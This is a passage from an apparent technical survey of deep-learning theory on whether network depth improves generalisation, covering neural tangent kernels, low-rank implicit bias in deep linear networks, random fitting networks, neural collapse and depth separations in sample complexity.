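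The result also concerns only the generalisation gap. Narrow, noisy layers may raise the training error by discarding information the network needs. He, Yu and Goldfeld say it is unclear how broadly the advantage of deep, narrow networks applies.

### Measures that move when test error does not

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with the true generalisation gap. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested many such measures and called them fragile, because small changes in training often altered them drastically while barely affecting the test error.

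One of their examples is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. They trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST. With small training sets and stochastic gradient descent, the path norm was about 100,000. Switching to Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with the same step size reduced it to about 0.1. Cutting Adam's step size to a tenth raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, falling slowly with stochastic gradient descent and rising with Adam.

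The scaling effect of cross-entropy described above probably causes this drift. Galanti and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why norm-based bounds tended to be higher for networks with lower test error in an earlier large-scale study.

Other measures were stable but did not reflect real differences in test error. Zhang and Louis examined a PAC-Bayes measure that compares the trained network with a distribution over weights chosen before training. Its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the data reflected the difficulty of each dataset, but by design it ignores the effects of training.

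Fragility is a particular problem when comparing depths. The best step size often changes with depth, so a measure that falls as networks get deeper may reflect the training settings rather than depth itself. Li and Xu avoided part of this problem by training all six residual networks in the same way, but they didn't check whether the Riemannian dimension would rank the networks similarly with another optimiser or step size.

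### Does any bound predict a benefit?

A theorem predicts a benefit from depth only if it gives a smaller bound for the deeper network under assumptions that hold for networks people use. He, Yu and Goldfeld's result for the Gibbs algorithm is the only one here with a bound that provably decreases with depth. It requires noise in every layer, and the effect of dropout is negligible at ordinary widths. The norm-based bounds and the construction by Bapu and colleagues show only that, under their conditions, adding layers need not make the guarantee much worse.

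Li and Xu's bound also allows deep networks to generalise well without yet predicting that depth helps, but it shows what such a prediction would require. If someone proved that training compresses features more strongly in deeper networks, by enough to outweigh the extra terms in the sum, the bound on the generalisation gap would be smaller for those networks. The proof would have to concern gradient descent, because the architecture alone does not guarantee such compression. A different kind of theorem could directly compare how many examples deep and shallow networks need.

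## Depth in infinitely wide networks

Training becomes easier to analyse as a network's layers get wider. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that, with suitably scaled weights, gradient descent on an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts a new input's label from the training labels, using a fixed measure of how similar the input is to each training example. For these networks, that measure is the neural tangent kernel, which has an exact formula at each depth. Researchers can therefore compare what deep and shallow networks learn, as well as what they can represent.

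### From a network to a kernel

Let θ be the list of all the weights, θ₀ their random starting values, and ∇f(x) the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start. If training moves the weights only slightly, the output is almost linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error for a training example x′ with label y′. The weights change by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), so the output at any other input x changes by

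−η(f(x′) − y′) k(x, x′), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The inner product k(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel. It is large if correcting the output at x′ also moves the output at x a lot. If the output starts at zero and training continues until the error is zero, the prediction is

f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y

Here y is the list of training labels, K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each training example.

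A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why the weights barely move. Its output is a weighted sum over the units, divided by √m. The derivative of the output with respect to each hidden weight is therefore of order 1/√m, and training changes what each unit computes by about that much, or about a thousandth with a million units. But m such changes, each divided by √m, can add up to a change of order 1 in the output. As m goes to infinity, the hidden features and the kernel stay as they were at the start of training.

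In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) correctly object that a hidden layer of m units does change as a whole, because m changes of order 1/√m have a combined length of order 1. But the layer's list of outputs has a length of order √m, so the relative change still vanishes as m grows. Their experiment seems far from this limit, since the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.10 to 0.14 when they tripled the width to 30,000.

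### The same decay at every depth

For fully connected ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on u, the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, write it using two functions:

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π

κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π

Let c be the similarity of the two inputs' hidden features. At depth one, c and k both equal u. Each further layer replaces k with k·κ₀(c) + κ₁(c), and c with κ₁(c).

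To see which functions such a kernel favours, Bietti and Bach split functions on the sphere into spherical harmonics. These are waves whose degree j plays the role of frequency. The kernel has an eigenvalue μⱼ for each degree and, with plenty of data spread evenly over the sphere, gradient descent fits the degree-j part of the target at a rate proportional to μⱼ. Bietti and Bach proved that for every depth L ≥ 3, with d input dimensions, μⱼ approaches

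C × j^(−d)

where C depends on d, on L and on whether j is odd or even. In ten dimensions, doubling the degree divides the eigenvalue by 1,024 at every depth. At depth two the decay is the same, except that without biases half of the high degrees have an eigenvalue of zero. A bias term removes this exception.

The rate depends on how sharply the kernel changes when two inputs nearly coincide. For u = 1 − t with small t, κ₀ is about 1 − (√2/π)√t and κ₁ is about 1 − t, so κ₀(κ₁(u)) also has a √t term. Extra layers change the coefficient of that term but not its exponent of ½, which determines the power −d.

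Eigenvalue decay matters for learning because noise hides the components with small eigenvalues. A learner has to suppress components whose eigenvalues are below some threshold, which can be lower with more data. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) uses the decay to calculate the effective number of remaining components, and from that how quickly the error of regularised least squares falls with more examples. The function spaces of kernels with the same decay contain the same functions. For evenly spread data and well-tuned regularisation, these kernels' errors also fall as the same power of the number of examples.

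The constants can still differ. C grows with depth, although a factor common to all degrees has no effect once the regularisation is tuned. Tuning does not cancel differences between low degrees, which may dominate at realistic sample sizes. In 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, there are 307,719 harmonics of degree two, so 50,000 evenly spread examples could not determine the degree-two part of a general target function. Real images vary in far fewer directions, but they also break the assumption behind the learning rates that examples are evenly spread.

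Bietti and Bach tested the kernels on 50,000 training images and averaged the test accuracy over five random splits. They included the Laplace kernel for comparison, which falls exponentially with the distance between inputs. It has no layers, but its eigenvalues decay at the same rate.

| Kernel | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| Depth 3 | 98.53% | 90.62% |
| Depth 4 | 98.49% | 90.55% |
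| Depth 5 | 98.46% | 90.50% |
| Laplace | 98.39% | 90.38% |

The theorem depends on the ReLU. If the units jump from 0 to 1 instead, and only the last layer learns, each added layer halves the exponent and the kernel can represent rougher functions. But gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers of such a network, because each unit's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

So depth gives fully connected ReLU networks no asymptotic benefit in this limit. If finite networks of this type do gain from depth as data grows, the cause must be something the limit omits, most obviously feature learning. If only other designs gain, such as convolutional networks, the architecture may be the cause. The theorem proves neither explanation, and it doesn't rule out gains at finite width or at particular sample sizes.

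### What very deep kernels lose

Repeating the layer rule shows how the kernel changes with depth. The table gives k for two pairs of inputs, as a fraction of an input's similarity to itself.

| Depth | Inputs 26° apart | Inputs 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the limit of infinite depth, every training example is equally similar to a new input, so every new input gets the same prediction. If the training labels average zero, that prediction is zero. Each training example is still more similar to itself than to the others, so the kernel can fit the training data exactly, but it does not generalise.

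Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how fast this happens. For ReLU networks with the standard scale of starting weights, predictions on new inputs shrink only in proportion to 1/depth. For other nonlinearities, such as tanh, the outcome depends on the scale of the starting weights and biases:

- In the "ordered" phase, different inputs become more and more alike as they pass through the layers. Training time grows exponentially with depth, but the predictions continue to depend on the input.
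- In the "chaotic" phase, even similar inputs become unrelated. Training is easy at any depth, but predictions on new inputs shrink to zero exponentially fast.
- On the boundary between the two, networks of any depth can train, and predictions shrink in proportion to 1/depth.

Xiao and colleagues checked this on convolutional networks of finite width, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 400 combinations of depth and weight scale. Far into the chaotic phase, the networks classified every training image correctly but had a test accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing.

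This collapse occurs when depth grows but the dataset stays the same size. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps a non-trivial output if its depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. That removes an obstacle to using deep kernels but doesn't make them better than shallow ones. The width must also stay much larger than the depth. Otherwise, according to earlier results that St-Arnaud and colleagues cite, the kernel varies greatly between random initialisations.

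### A convolutional kernel that changes with depth

Nichani and colleagues, who found that test loss eventually rises with depth in residual networks, looked for the cause in a much simpler model. It is an infinitely wide convolutional network with no nonlinearity, whose last step averages each channel over all positions (pooling). For inputs with p pixels in a row and D convolutional layers, the kernel is

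k(x, x′) = xᵀ Θ x′

where Θ is a p × p matrix that depends on D. With no convolutional layers, every entry of Θ is 1, and the kernel compares only the total brightness of two images. With filters three pixels wide and zeros beyond the image's edge, each layer replaces every entry of Θ with the sum of itself and its two neighbours along the same diagonal. For four pixels, ignoring an overall scale, the first steps are:

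| D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 1 | 5 5 4 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 2 3 3 2 | 5 8 7 4 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 2 3 3 2 | 4 7 8 5 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 2 2 2 | 1 4 5 5 |

Entries on the main diagonal compare a pixel with the same pixel in the other image. These entries eventually grow by a factor of 2.62 per layer, compared with 2.41 for adjacent pixels, 2 for pixels two apart and 1 for the corners. After 20 layers, the largest entry for adjacent pixels is 20% of the largest on the main diagonal, and for pixels two apart it is 0.4%. In the limit of infinite depth, only the main diagonal remains, so the kernel compares images pixel by pixel and ignores relations between neighbours.

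Between these extremes, the kernel combines pixels over patches that shrink as depth grows. Suppose the correct label is x·β plus noise, where β is a list of coefficients. Nichani and colleagues proved that the part of the test error unrelated to noise cannot increase, and generally falls, as Θ moves towards ββᵀ. An intermediate depth should therefore work best if the correct rule adds up brightness over medium-sized patches. They tested this on 100 MNIST images of zeros and ones by repeatedly fitting ten images and measuring the loss on all 100. The loss was lowest at roughly the depth where Θ was closest to the direction of β.

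Their more realistic test used ReLU convolutional kernels on CIFAR-10, with 250 aeroplanes and 250 trucks for training and another 500 images for testing. Kernel regression has no random initialisation or step size, and it fits the training data exactly at every depth. As depth increased, test loss fell and then rose. With 100 training images per class, the same pattern appeared for two, five and ten classes.

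The linear model explains only part of this result. The aeroplane and truck kernels came from networks that give each pixel position its own output weights instead of pooling. In the linear model, Θ then starts with entries only on the main diagonal, and no later layer can add links between pixels. If the padding also wraps around the image, the linear kernel doesn't change with depth. The ReLU kernel's loss fell and then rose with both kinds of padding, so the nonlinearity must matter. The loss of information that Xiao and colleagues describe could account for the rise at large depths.

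The initial fall in test loss is evidence that depth can help without feature learning, since the features are fixed and every kernel fits the data. It suggests that architecture partly explains why depth helps convolutional networks, though 500 images from two classes are limited evidence for this.

### Taking depth to infinity as well

In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive a kernel from great depth instead of great width. In their network, evenly spaced layers feed directly into the output through shortcuts, and each layer must shrink the difference between any two of its inputs to at most a fixed fraction of its size. If that fraction is 0.9, a difference falls to at most about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers, so the later layers contribute little information about the input. The kernel's definition also multiplies each gradient by the layer's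 weights, so this kernel is not the inner product that describes gradient descent. The proof that the kernel stays fixed during training still requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of shortcuts.

Tian and colleagues compared a network of width 20 with 25 shortcuts to a wide network with one hidden layer, using at most 750 training images. The deep network's kernel was less accurate before training. After training, it was about equal on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and clearly better on CIFAR-10. A fixed kernel could not have improved, so these results are stronger evidence about feature learning than about the limit in their theorem.

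Work from 2026 takes width and depth to infinity together while letting features change. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, studied residual networks with L blocks, M hidden units per block and D numbers passed between blocks. After a fixed number of training steps, with some gradients clipped and D at most proportional to M, the network differs from its infinite limit by an amount of order

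1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

They conjecture a smaller error for the output alone, which would favour making M and D grow as the square of the depth. Doubling the depth would then multiply the number of parameters by 32. This rule only concerns how closely a network approximates its limit, which may itself generalise well or badly. The constants also grow extremely fast with the number of training steps and examples.

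The order in which width and depth grow can matter too. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) divided each block's output by √L and trained on a single example. With ordinary gradient descent, the average squared output after one step grows without bound as depth increases at any fixed width, because of rare, extreme starting weights. Clipping the gradients prevents this, and the network then reaches the same limit in either order.

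Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, used the same scaling for nonlinear networks with one weight layer per block. Gradient descent uses each weight matrix to compute both the output and the gradient, which creates correlations that complicate the analysis. They proved that these correlations become negligible as depth grows, which gives a simpler description of training with changing features. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at width 128, deeper networks had lower test loss, but they also had lower training loss, so the improvement may have come from a better fit to the training data.

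## Whether depth favours simple functions

According to one popular hypothesis, extra layers make training more likely to select a simple function from the many that fit the data. If the true rule is also simple, the deeper network will predict new examples better than a shallower network that fits the training data equally well.

Testing this hypothesis requires networks in which depth does not also add expressive power. Deep linear networks meet this condition. Without σ and the biases, a network of depth L multiplies its input by the matrix

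W = W_L … W₂W₁

If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the network can produce the same matrices W at every depth. The approximation error is therefore also the same, so any effect of depth on what the network learns cannot come from expressive power.

For a matrix, simplicity usually means low rank. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number that are not zero. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank five has 975 degrees of freedom instead of 10,000, so a method that favours low rank can recover it from far fewer examples.

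### The cheapest way to build a matrix

The training loss often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty favours matrices that the network can build from small weights, and the network's depth affects which matrices those are.

Suppose first that W is a single positive number σ, the product of L numbers. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the squares of these numbers add up to at least Lσ^(2/L), and they reach this minimum when every factor equals σ^(1/L). A larger matrix can pass each singular value through the layers separately, at a total cost of

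L × (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

A standard inequality for products of matrices shows that no other choice of factors gives a smaller value. The table lists this minimum value, divided by L, for two matrices.

| Depth L | Singular values 2 and 0 | Singular values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

With one layer, the penalty is smaller for the rank-two matrix. With two layers it is the same for both matrices, and with more layers it is smaller for the rank-one matrix. As the number of layers L grows, each nonzero singular value contributes about 1 to the penalty divided by L, which therefore approaches the rank. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses this approximation to explain why penalised deep networks tend towards low rank, and finds that ReLUs change the effect little.

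This preference can change a network's predictions. Suppose the training data give the two diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, both equal to 1, and the network has to predict the other two. Filling them with zeros gives singular values of 1 and 1, and filling them with ones gives 2 and 0. The penalty favours zeros at depth one, but at depth four it favours ones or, equally, minus ones, which also give singular values of 2 and 0. The deeper network is right if the hidden entries are ones, which give the true matrix rank one, but wrong if they are zeros.

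### Gradient descent without a penalty

Depth can favour low rank even without a penalty. Take a single positive number again, σ = aᴸ, with L equal factors, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to σ. By the chain rule, gradient descent with very small steps changes each factor at the rate −g·a^(L−1). The product therefore changes at the rate

−g × L × σ^(2−2/L)

With one layer, the size of σ makes no difference to its speed. With two layers the speed is proportional to σ, and with very many layers it is almost proportional to σ².

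Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that each singular value of W follows the same rule, with g measured along that singular value's direction. They assumed infinitesimal steps and "balanced" starting weights, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers. The weights are approximately balanced when they all start close to zero.

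The rule lets large singular values pull ahead of small ones. Suppose two of them start at 0.001, and the slope along the first is always twice the slope along the second. Solving the equations gives the size of the second when the first reaches 1:

| Depth | Second singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 0.0038 |

The final matrix clearly has rank two at depth one, but is almost rank one at depth three or four. When there are many singular values, they tend to grow one after another, and training may fit the data before most of them have grown. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that, under certain technical conditions, this process provably finds the lowest-rank matrix.

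Arora and colleagues tested the effect by hiding some of the entries of random 100 × 100 matrices of rank five or ten. They trained linear networks of depths two, three and four on the remaining entries, with hidden layers wide enough to produce any matrix. When few entries were visible, the networks of depths three and four predicted the hidden entries much more accurately than the network of depth two. With more visible entries, every depth did well. Adding a third layer therefore reduced the number of training examples needed here, but adding a fourth helped almost no further.

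Smaller starting weights also lowered the rank at depth two. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow network might match the deeper ones, but only with starting weights far smaller than those in normal use.

The effect also depends on how training starts. Arora and colleagues proved that, for certain sets of measurements, gradient descent finds the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values at any depth of two or more if every layer starts as the same tiny multiple of the identity matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, if every factor starts out diagonal, gradient descent keeps it diagonal, so the network predicts zeros for the hidden entries at every depth, even though ones or minus ones would give a lower penalty at depth four. Gradient descent therefore doesn't simply minimise the penalty, and Arora and colleagues doubt that any single norm describes what it does.

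Another exception is a linear network with a single output that separates two classes. Arora and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent on such a network finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the network's depth.

### Low rank in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear network has no single matrix W, so researchers must define its rank another way. One option is to count the numbers it needs to carry from one stage to the next. If a function of 100 inputs depends only on two weighted sums of them, the network needs to carry only those two sums, however complicated the next stage is. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) uses a related definition and proves that a penalty on squared weights favours low-rank functions in infinitely deep networks. Its other results suggest that the same holds at large finite depths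 and that, at the right depth, the learned function has about the same rank as the true one.

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured the rank of the features in the last hidden layer. They computed the similarity between the features of every pair of test examples, put these similarities in a matrix, and took its effective rank:

−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

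Here the s's are the matrix's singular values, rescaled to add up to 1. The effective rank is zero if only one is nonzero, and highest if all are equal.

Effective rank fell as depth increased from 1 to 16 in networks with random weights. It also fell with depth in trained networks, even among those that had all reached zero training error. In one such comparison, networks of depths four and eight generalised better than deeper and shallower ones, whose effective ranks were further from the right value for the task.

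Huh and colleagues then tested other possible causes. In linear networks, they replaced gradient descent with several other methods, including an evolutionary search and picking the best of 100,000 random networks. Deeper networks ended with a lower effective rank under every method. They also gave shallow networks the same low-rank starting distribution as a 32-layer network, but the shallow networks still tended to finish at a higher rank. They therefore attribute the preference mainly to the architecture, and conjecture that a larger share of the possible weight settings produces low-rank features in a deeper network.

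Their most practical experiment added depth to an image classifier without changing which functions it could compute. The classifier had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they replaced each layer's weights with a product of two, four or eight linear factors, with no nonlinearity between them. The table gives the highest test accuracy each network reached during training, which slightly inflates all the figures.

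| Linear factors per layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Expressive power cannot explain these large gains, but it is less clear whether low rank can. When Huh and colleagues penalised effective rank directly, accuracy stayed at 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose only to 57.2% on CIFAR-100. Penalising the absolute size of the weights raised it more, to 87.4% and 60.0%. Splitting a layer into factors also changes the speed and direction of gradient descent, so lower rank may be partly a side effect of whatever improved the accuracy.

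On ImageNet, splitting each layer into two factors raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the eight-layer AlexNet, 0.9 for a 10-layer residual network and 0.4 for an 18-layer one. Huh and colleagues report that networks with 34 or more layers did worse when split this way.

### Random networks that fit the data

If the preference for low rank comes from the architecture, it should persist under Guess and Check, which replaces gradient descent by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. Alexander and colleagues proved that it does in one simple case. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from n measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit.

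The theorem about depth makes four main assumptions:

- The network is linear.
- The true matrix has rank one, and its squared entries add up to 1.
- The measurements approximately preserve the size of every matrix of rank one or two.
- Guess and Check draws the weights from a normal distribution, then rescales them so that the squared entries of the product W also add up to 1.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a random network fits the measurements but generalises badly is at most a constant divided by the depth. A network generalises badly if its loss on new measurements exceeds a fixed multiple of the training-loss threshold.

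The proof starts from the fact that a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If the largest singular value outgrew the second by 10% per layer, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 layers. Most deep random networks therefore produce a nearly rank-one matrix, like the true matrix. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so by the third assumption their measurements differ if the matrices do. A nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements must then be close to the true one.

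Width has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as width grows at a fixed depth, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. The proof covers linear networks and networks with an antisymmetric nonlinearity such as tanh. In a very wide network, the entries of W behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some measurements gives no information about the others. But gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix at depth two, whatever the width. Gradient descent is therefore essential for wide, shallow networks of this kind, but not for narrow, very deep ones.

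Experiments on 5 × 5 rank-one matrices, with 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems. Guess and Check improved as depth increased from two to ten and got worse as width increased. The same happened with tanh and with a variant of the ReLU, which the depth theorem does not cover.

This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's experiments on small image classifiers, in which random networks that fit the training data became less accurate as depth increased. Alexander and colleagues suggest that confounding factors may explain that finding. The theorem doesn't contradict the finding, because Peleg and Hein's networks were nonlinear and nothing guarantees that their tasks had a low-rank solution. Pakman and colleagues used larger training sets, but their results were also inconclusive, since an extra layer sometimes helped their random networks and sometimes harmed them.

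The assumptions also favour depth heavily. The random networks nearly always produce matrices close to rank one, and the true matrix has rank one. If the true matrix had two equal singular values instead, very deep random networks would almost never produce a matrix close to it. The theorem shows that depth can help without gradient descent, but only for a target that matches what deep random networks tend to produce.

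### A small network inside a large one

A theorem from October 2026 covers nonlinear networks and doesn't mention rank. Madhow and Wang consider ReLU networks of width W with D hidden layers, whose weights and biases all lie between −M and M. They draw one at random from all those that fit n noiseless examples to within a tolerance τ. Suppose a smaller network, of width w with d hidden layers, computes the true function to within τ/2. Then, with high probability, the fraction of new examples on which the random network misses by more than τ is at most of order

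wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. What counts as simple here is a function that a small network can compute.

The proof shows that a large network can contain the small one in a great many ways. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, ten units in each layer compute what the small network computes, and strongly negative biases keep the other 990 at zero. A typical layer has a million weights, and 990,000 of them can take any value because they multiply the outputs of those 990 units, which are always zero. Only the other 10,000 weights and the 1,000 biases have to stay within narrow ranges.

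The number of restricted parameters over D layers is therefore of order wWD. If each must fall in a fraction 1/q of its range, networks that work in this way make up at least q^(−wWD) of all weight settings. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction t of all inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above wWD ln q, then among the networks that fit the examples, those that work in this way far outnumber those with error above t. The factor d enters through ln q. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may require narrower ranges.

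If the small network has three hidden layers and the large one has 20, wdWD is 600,000. With 10 million examples, the expression equals 6%. The large network has about 20 million parameters, so a bound proportional to that number would be about 200%, which is uninformative. However, the 6% is not a guarantee, because the full bound also includes a logarithmic factor. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and τ = 0.01, that factor is about 17, which alone pushes the bound above 100%.

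Doubling the large network to 40 hidden layers raises the error bound from 6% to 12%, because each added layer has to pass on the ten useful signals and keep the other units inactive. The theorem therefore limits how much unnecessary depth can increase the error, but it does not prove that the extra depth helps. It also does not prove that the extra depth does harm, since the true error may rise more slowly than the bound or even fall.

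The bound can still favour a deep network over a shallow one if the target has a compact form only at greater depth. For example, the 20-fold sawtooth can be represented with 20 hidden layers of two units each, so wdWD is 80,000 for a network with 20 hidden layers of width 100. With one hidden layer, w and W must both be at least a million, and wdWD exceeds a trillion. These figures compare upper limits on error, so they don't show that the deep network's actual error is lower.

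Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If m labels are wrong, the bound gains a term of order Wdm/n, and the network may need extra width to memorise them. In the example above, 1% of wrong labels would make this term 30, or 3,000%, so the guarantee is useful only if almost every label is correct. The proof builds on earlier work by Buzaglo and colleagues, which required noiseless labels and weights from a finite set of values.

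A related theorem gives conditions under which random fitting networks make no errors at all. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, treat each training example as an equation that the weights must satisfy. Each new equation removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong weight settings that still fit, but it removes nothing from the set of correct ones. The wrong settings eventually have the lower dimension, and a random draw then avoids them with probability 1. This happens after at most

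(number of parameters) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1

examples. The result requires noiseless data, an exact fit and a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU.

For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues show that this threshold is at most one more than the number of parameters in the network that generated the labels, however deep or wide the trained network is. If the labels come from a linear rule with ten inputs and an offset, which has 11 parameters, the threshold is at most 12 examples at every depth. But 11 examples in general position determine such a rule, whatever network fits them, so the result doesn't show that depth helps. The theorem for nonlinear networks assumes that the trained network and the one that generated the labels have the same depth, so it doesn't address extra layers.

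### When the target is not simple

A preference for simple functions should hurt when the right function is complicated, and experiments confirm this. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers on linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted the training data perfectly at every rank, but the training loss of deeper networks rose with depth and with the rank of the function. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings but could not rule out that a better optimiser would remove the problem. Because the deeper networks failed to fit the data, this is an optimisation error rather than a choice among functions that fit equally well.

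Low rank can do harm even when a network fits its data. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies classifiers with K classes. A well-trained classifier usually ends in neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around one point and these K points are as far apart in angle as possible. This arrangement has rank K − 1.

Garrod and colleagues analysed a linear network whose input features are trained along with its weights, using cross-entropy without a weight penalty. They proved that neural collapse stops being the best arrangement once the network is deep enough, where the best arrangement puts the correct class as far ahead of the others as possible for a given size of weights. Three layers of weights after the features are enough for any problem with at least four classes. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry conditions,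 the best arrangement has rank two, with the classes spaced evenly around a circle.

Low-rank arrangements have an advantage because they shrink less when matrices multiply. If r singular values share a matrix's size equally, each is proportional to 1/√r, so the product of many such matrices is larger when r is small. With ten classes and four layers after the features, the circle produces scores about 20 times as large as neural collapse for the same size of weights. Neighbouring classes are much closer together in angle on the circle, but the correct class's lead is still 1.6 times as large. With three layers instead of four, the circle does worse than neural collapse.

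Garrod and colleagues expected low-rank solutions to generalise worse because larger scores lower the training loss but don't help the network tell similar classes apart. They tested this by attaching fully connected ReLU layers of various depths and widths to a 20-layer residual network. As they added layers, the effective rank of the average class scores fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, more strongly on MNIST. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, lower effective rank generally went with worse generalisation.

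Wider layers generally raised the effective rank, so depth and width had opposite effects on it, as in Alexander and colleagues' random networks. The true matrix in their work had rank one, so lowering the rank brought the network closer to it. But separating ten classes as widely as possible takes rank nine, so lowering the rank below that made the classes harder to tell apart.

Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity. The 20-fold sawtooth has a single input, so a network can compute it while passing one number from stage to stage, yet it has over a million pieces. Huh and colleagues say that their results concern the simplicity of a network's features, not of the function it computes. Mori and Ueda found that deeper networks can be more sensitive to changes in a single input. A deep network may respond to fewer directions in its input than a shallow one but be more sensitive along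 them.

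## When a deep network needs fewer examples in principle

A preference for simple functions helps only if it suits the target function. Theorists also study how many examples networks of each depth need to learn a given target. A separation in sample complexity is a theorem that, for some family of targets, the number of examples needed grows far faster with the number of input variables for shallow networks than for deeper ones.

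The depth separations described earlier concern how many units a network needs, so they disappear if the shallow network can be infinitely wide. A separation in sample complexity can remain even at infinite width, because it depends on which of the many functions that fit the sample a learning rule selects.

The theorems below replace training with an ideal rule that returns either the network in some class with the lowest training error or, among the networks that fit the training data, the one with the smallest weights. They do not show that gradient descent would find that network.

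### Three layers against two at any width

Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved the first separation of this kind. They define the cost of a function f at depth L as

R_L(f) = (smallest sum of squared weights and biases that produces f) / L

where the network can be as wide as necessary. The usual penalty on squared weights is therefore a penalty on this cost. Parkinson and colleagues consider every rule whose output no other network of the same depth beats on both training loss and cost. Minimising the training loss plus any positive multiple of the cost is one such rule.

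Each input consists of two random points, u and v, on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The label is ψ(√d u·v), where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. For this target, they prove that:

- at depth two, if d is large enough and there are fewer than 2^(cd) examples, the expected squared test error is at least 0.0001, where c is a positive constant;
- at depth three, on the order of d¹⁵ log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough for a test error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

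The depth-two result holds even if someone who knows the test error chooses the strength of the penalty. For the depth-three result, it is enough to choose the network with the smallest penalty among those with a training loss of at most ε/4.

The shallow network fails because memorising the sample costs less than computing the target. Any depth-two network of cost R, however wide, has a near-copy with about 3R²/ε² hidden units that differs from it by at most ε. A target that needs exponentially many units at depth two therefore also has an exponential cost, and Daniely had already proved that a very similar target needs that many. Memorising is much cheaper. For each training example, three ReLUs can form a narrow ridge that equals the label at that example and zero at all the others. Random points on high-dimensional spheres lie far apart, so the ridges need not be very steep. With probability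 at least ½, the cost of memorising m examples is at most

32√2 × m^((d+3)/(d−1))

which is nearly proportional to m when d is large. The rule cannot return anything more expensive, because the memorising network would then have a lower cost and no training loss. Until the sample is exponentially large, the returned network is too cheap to approximate the target.

At depth three, the target itself is cheap. The first hidden layer approximates squares, which give the inner product through

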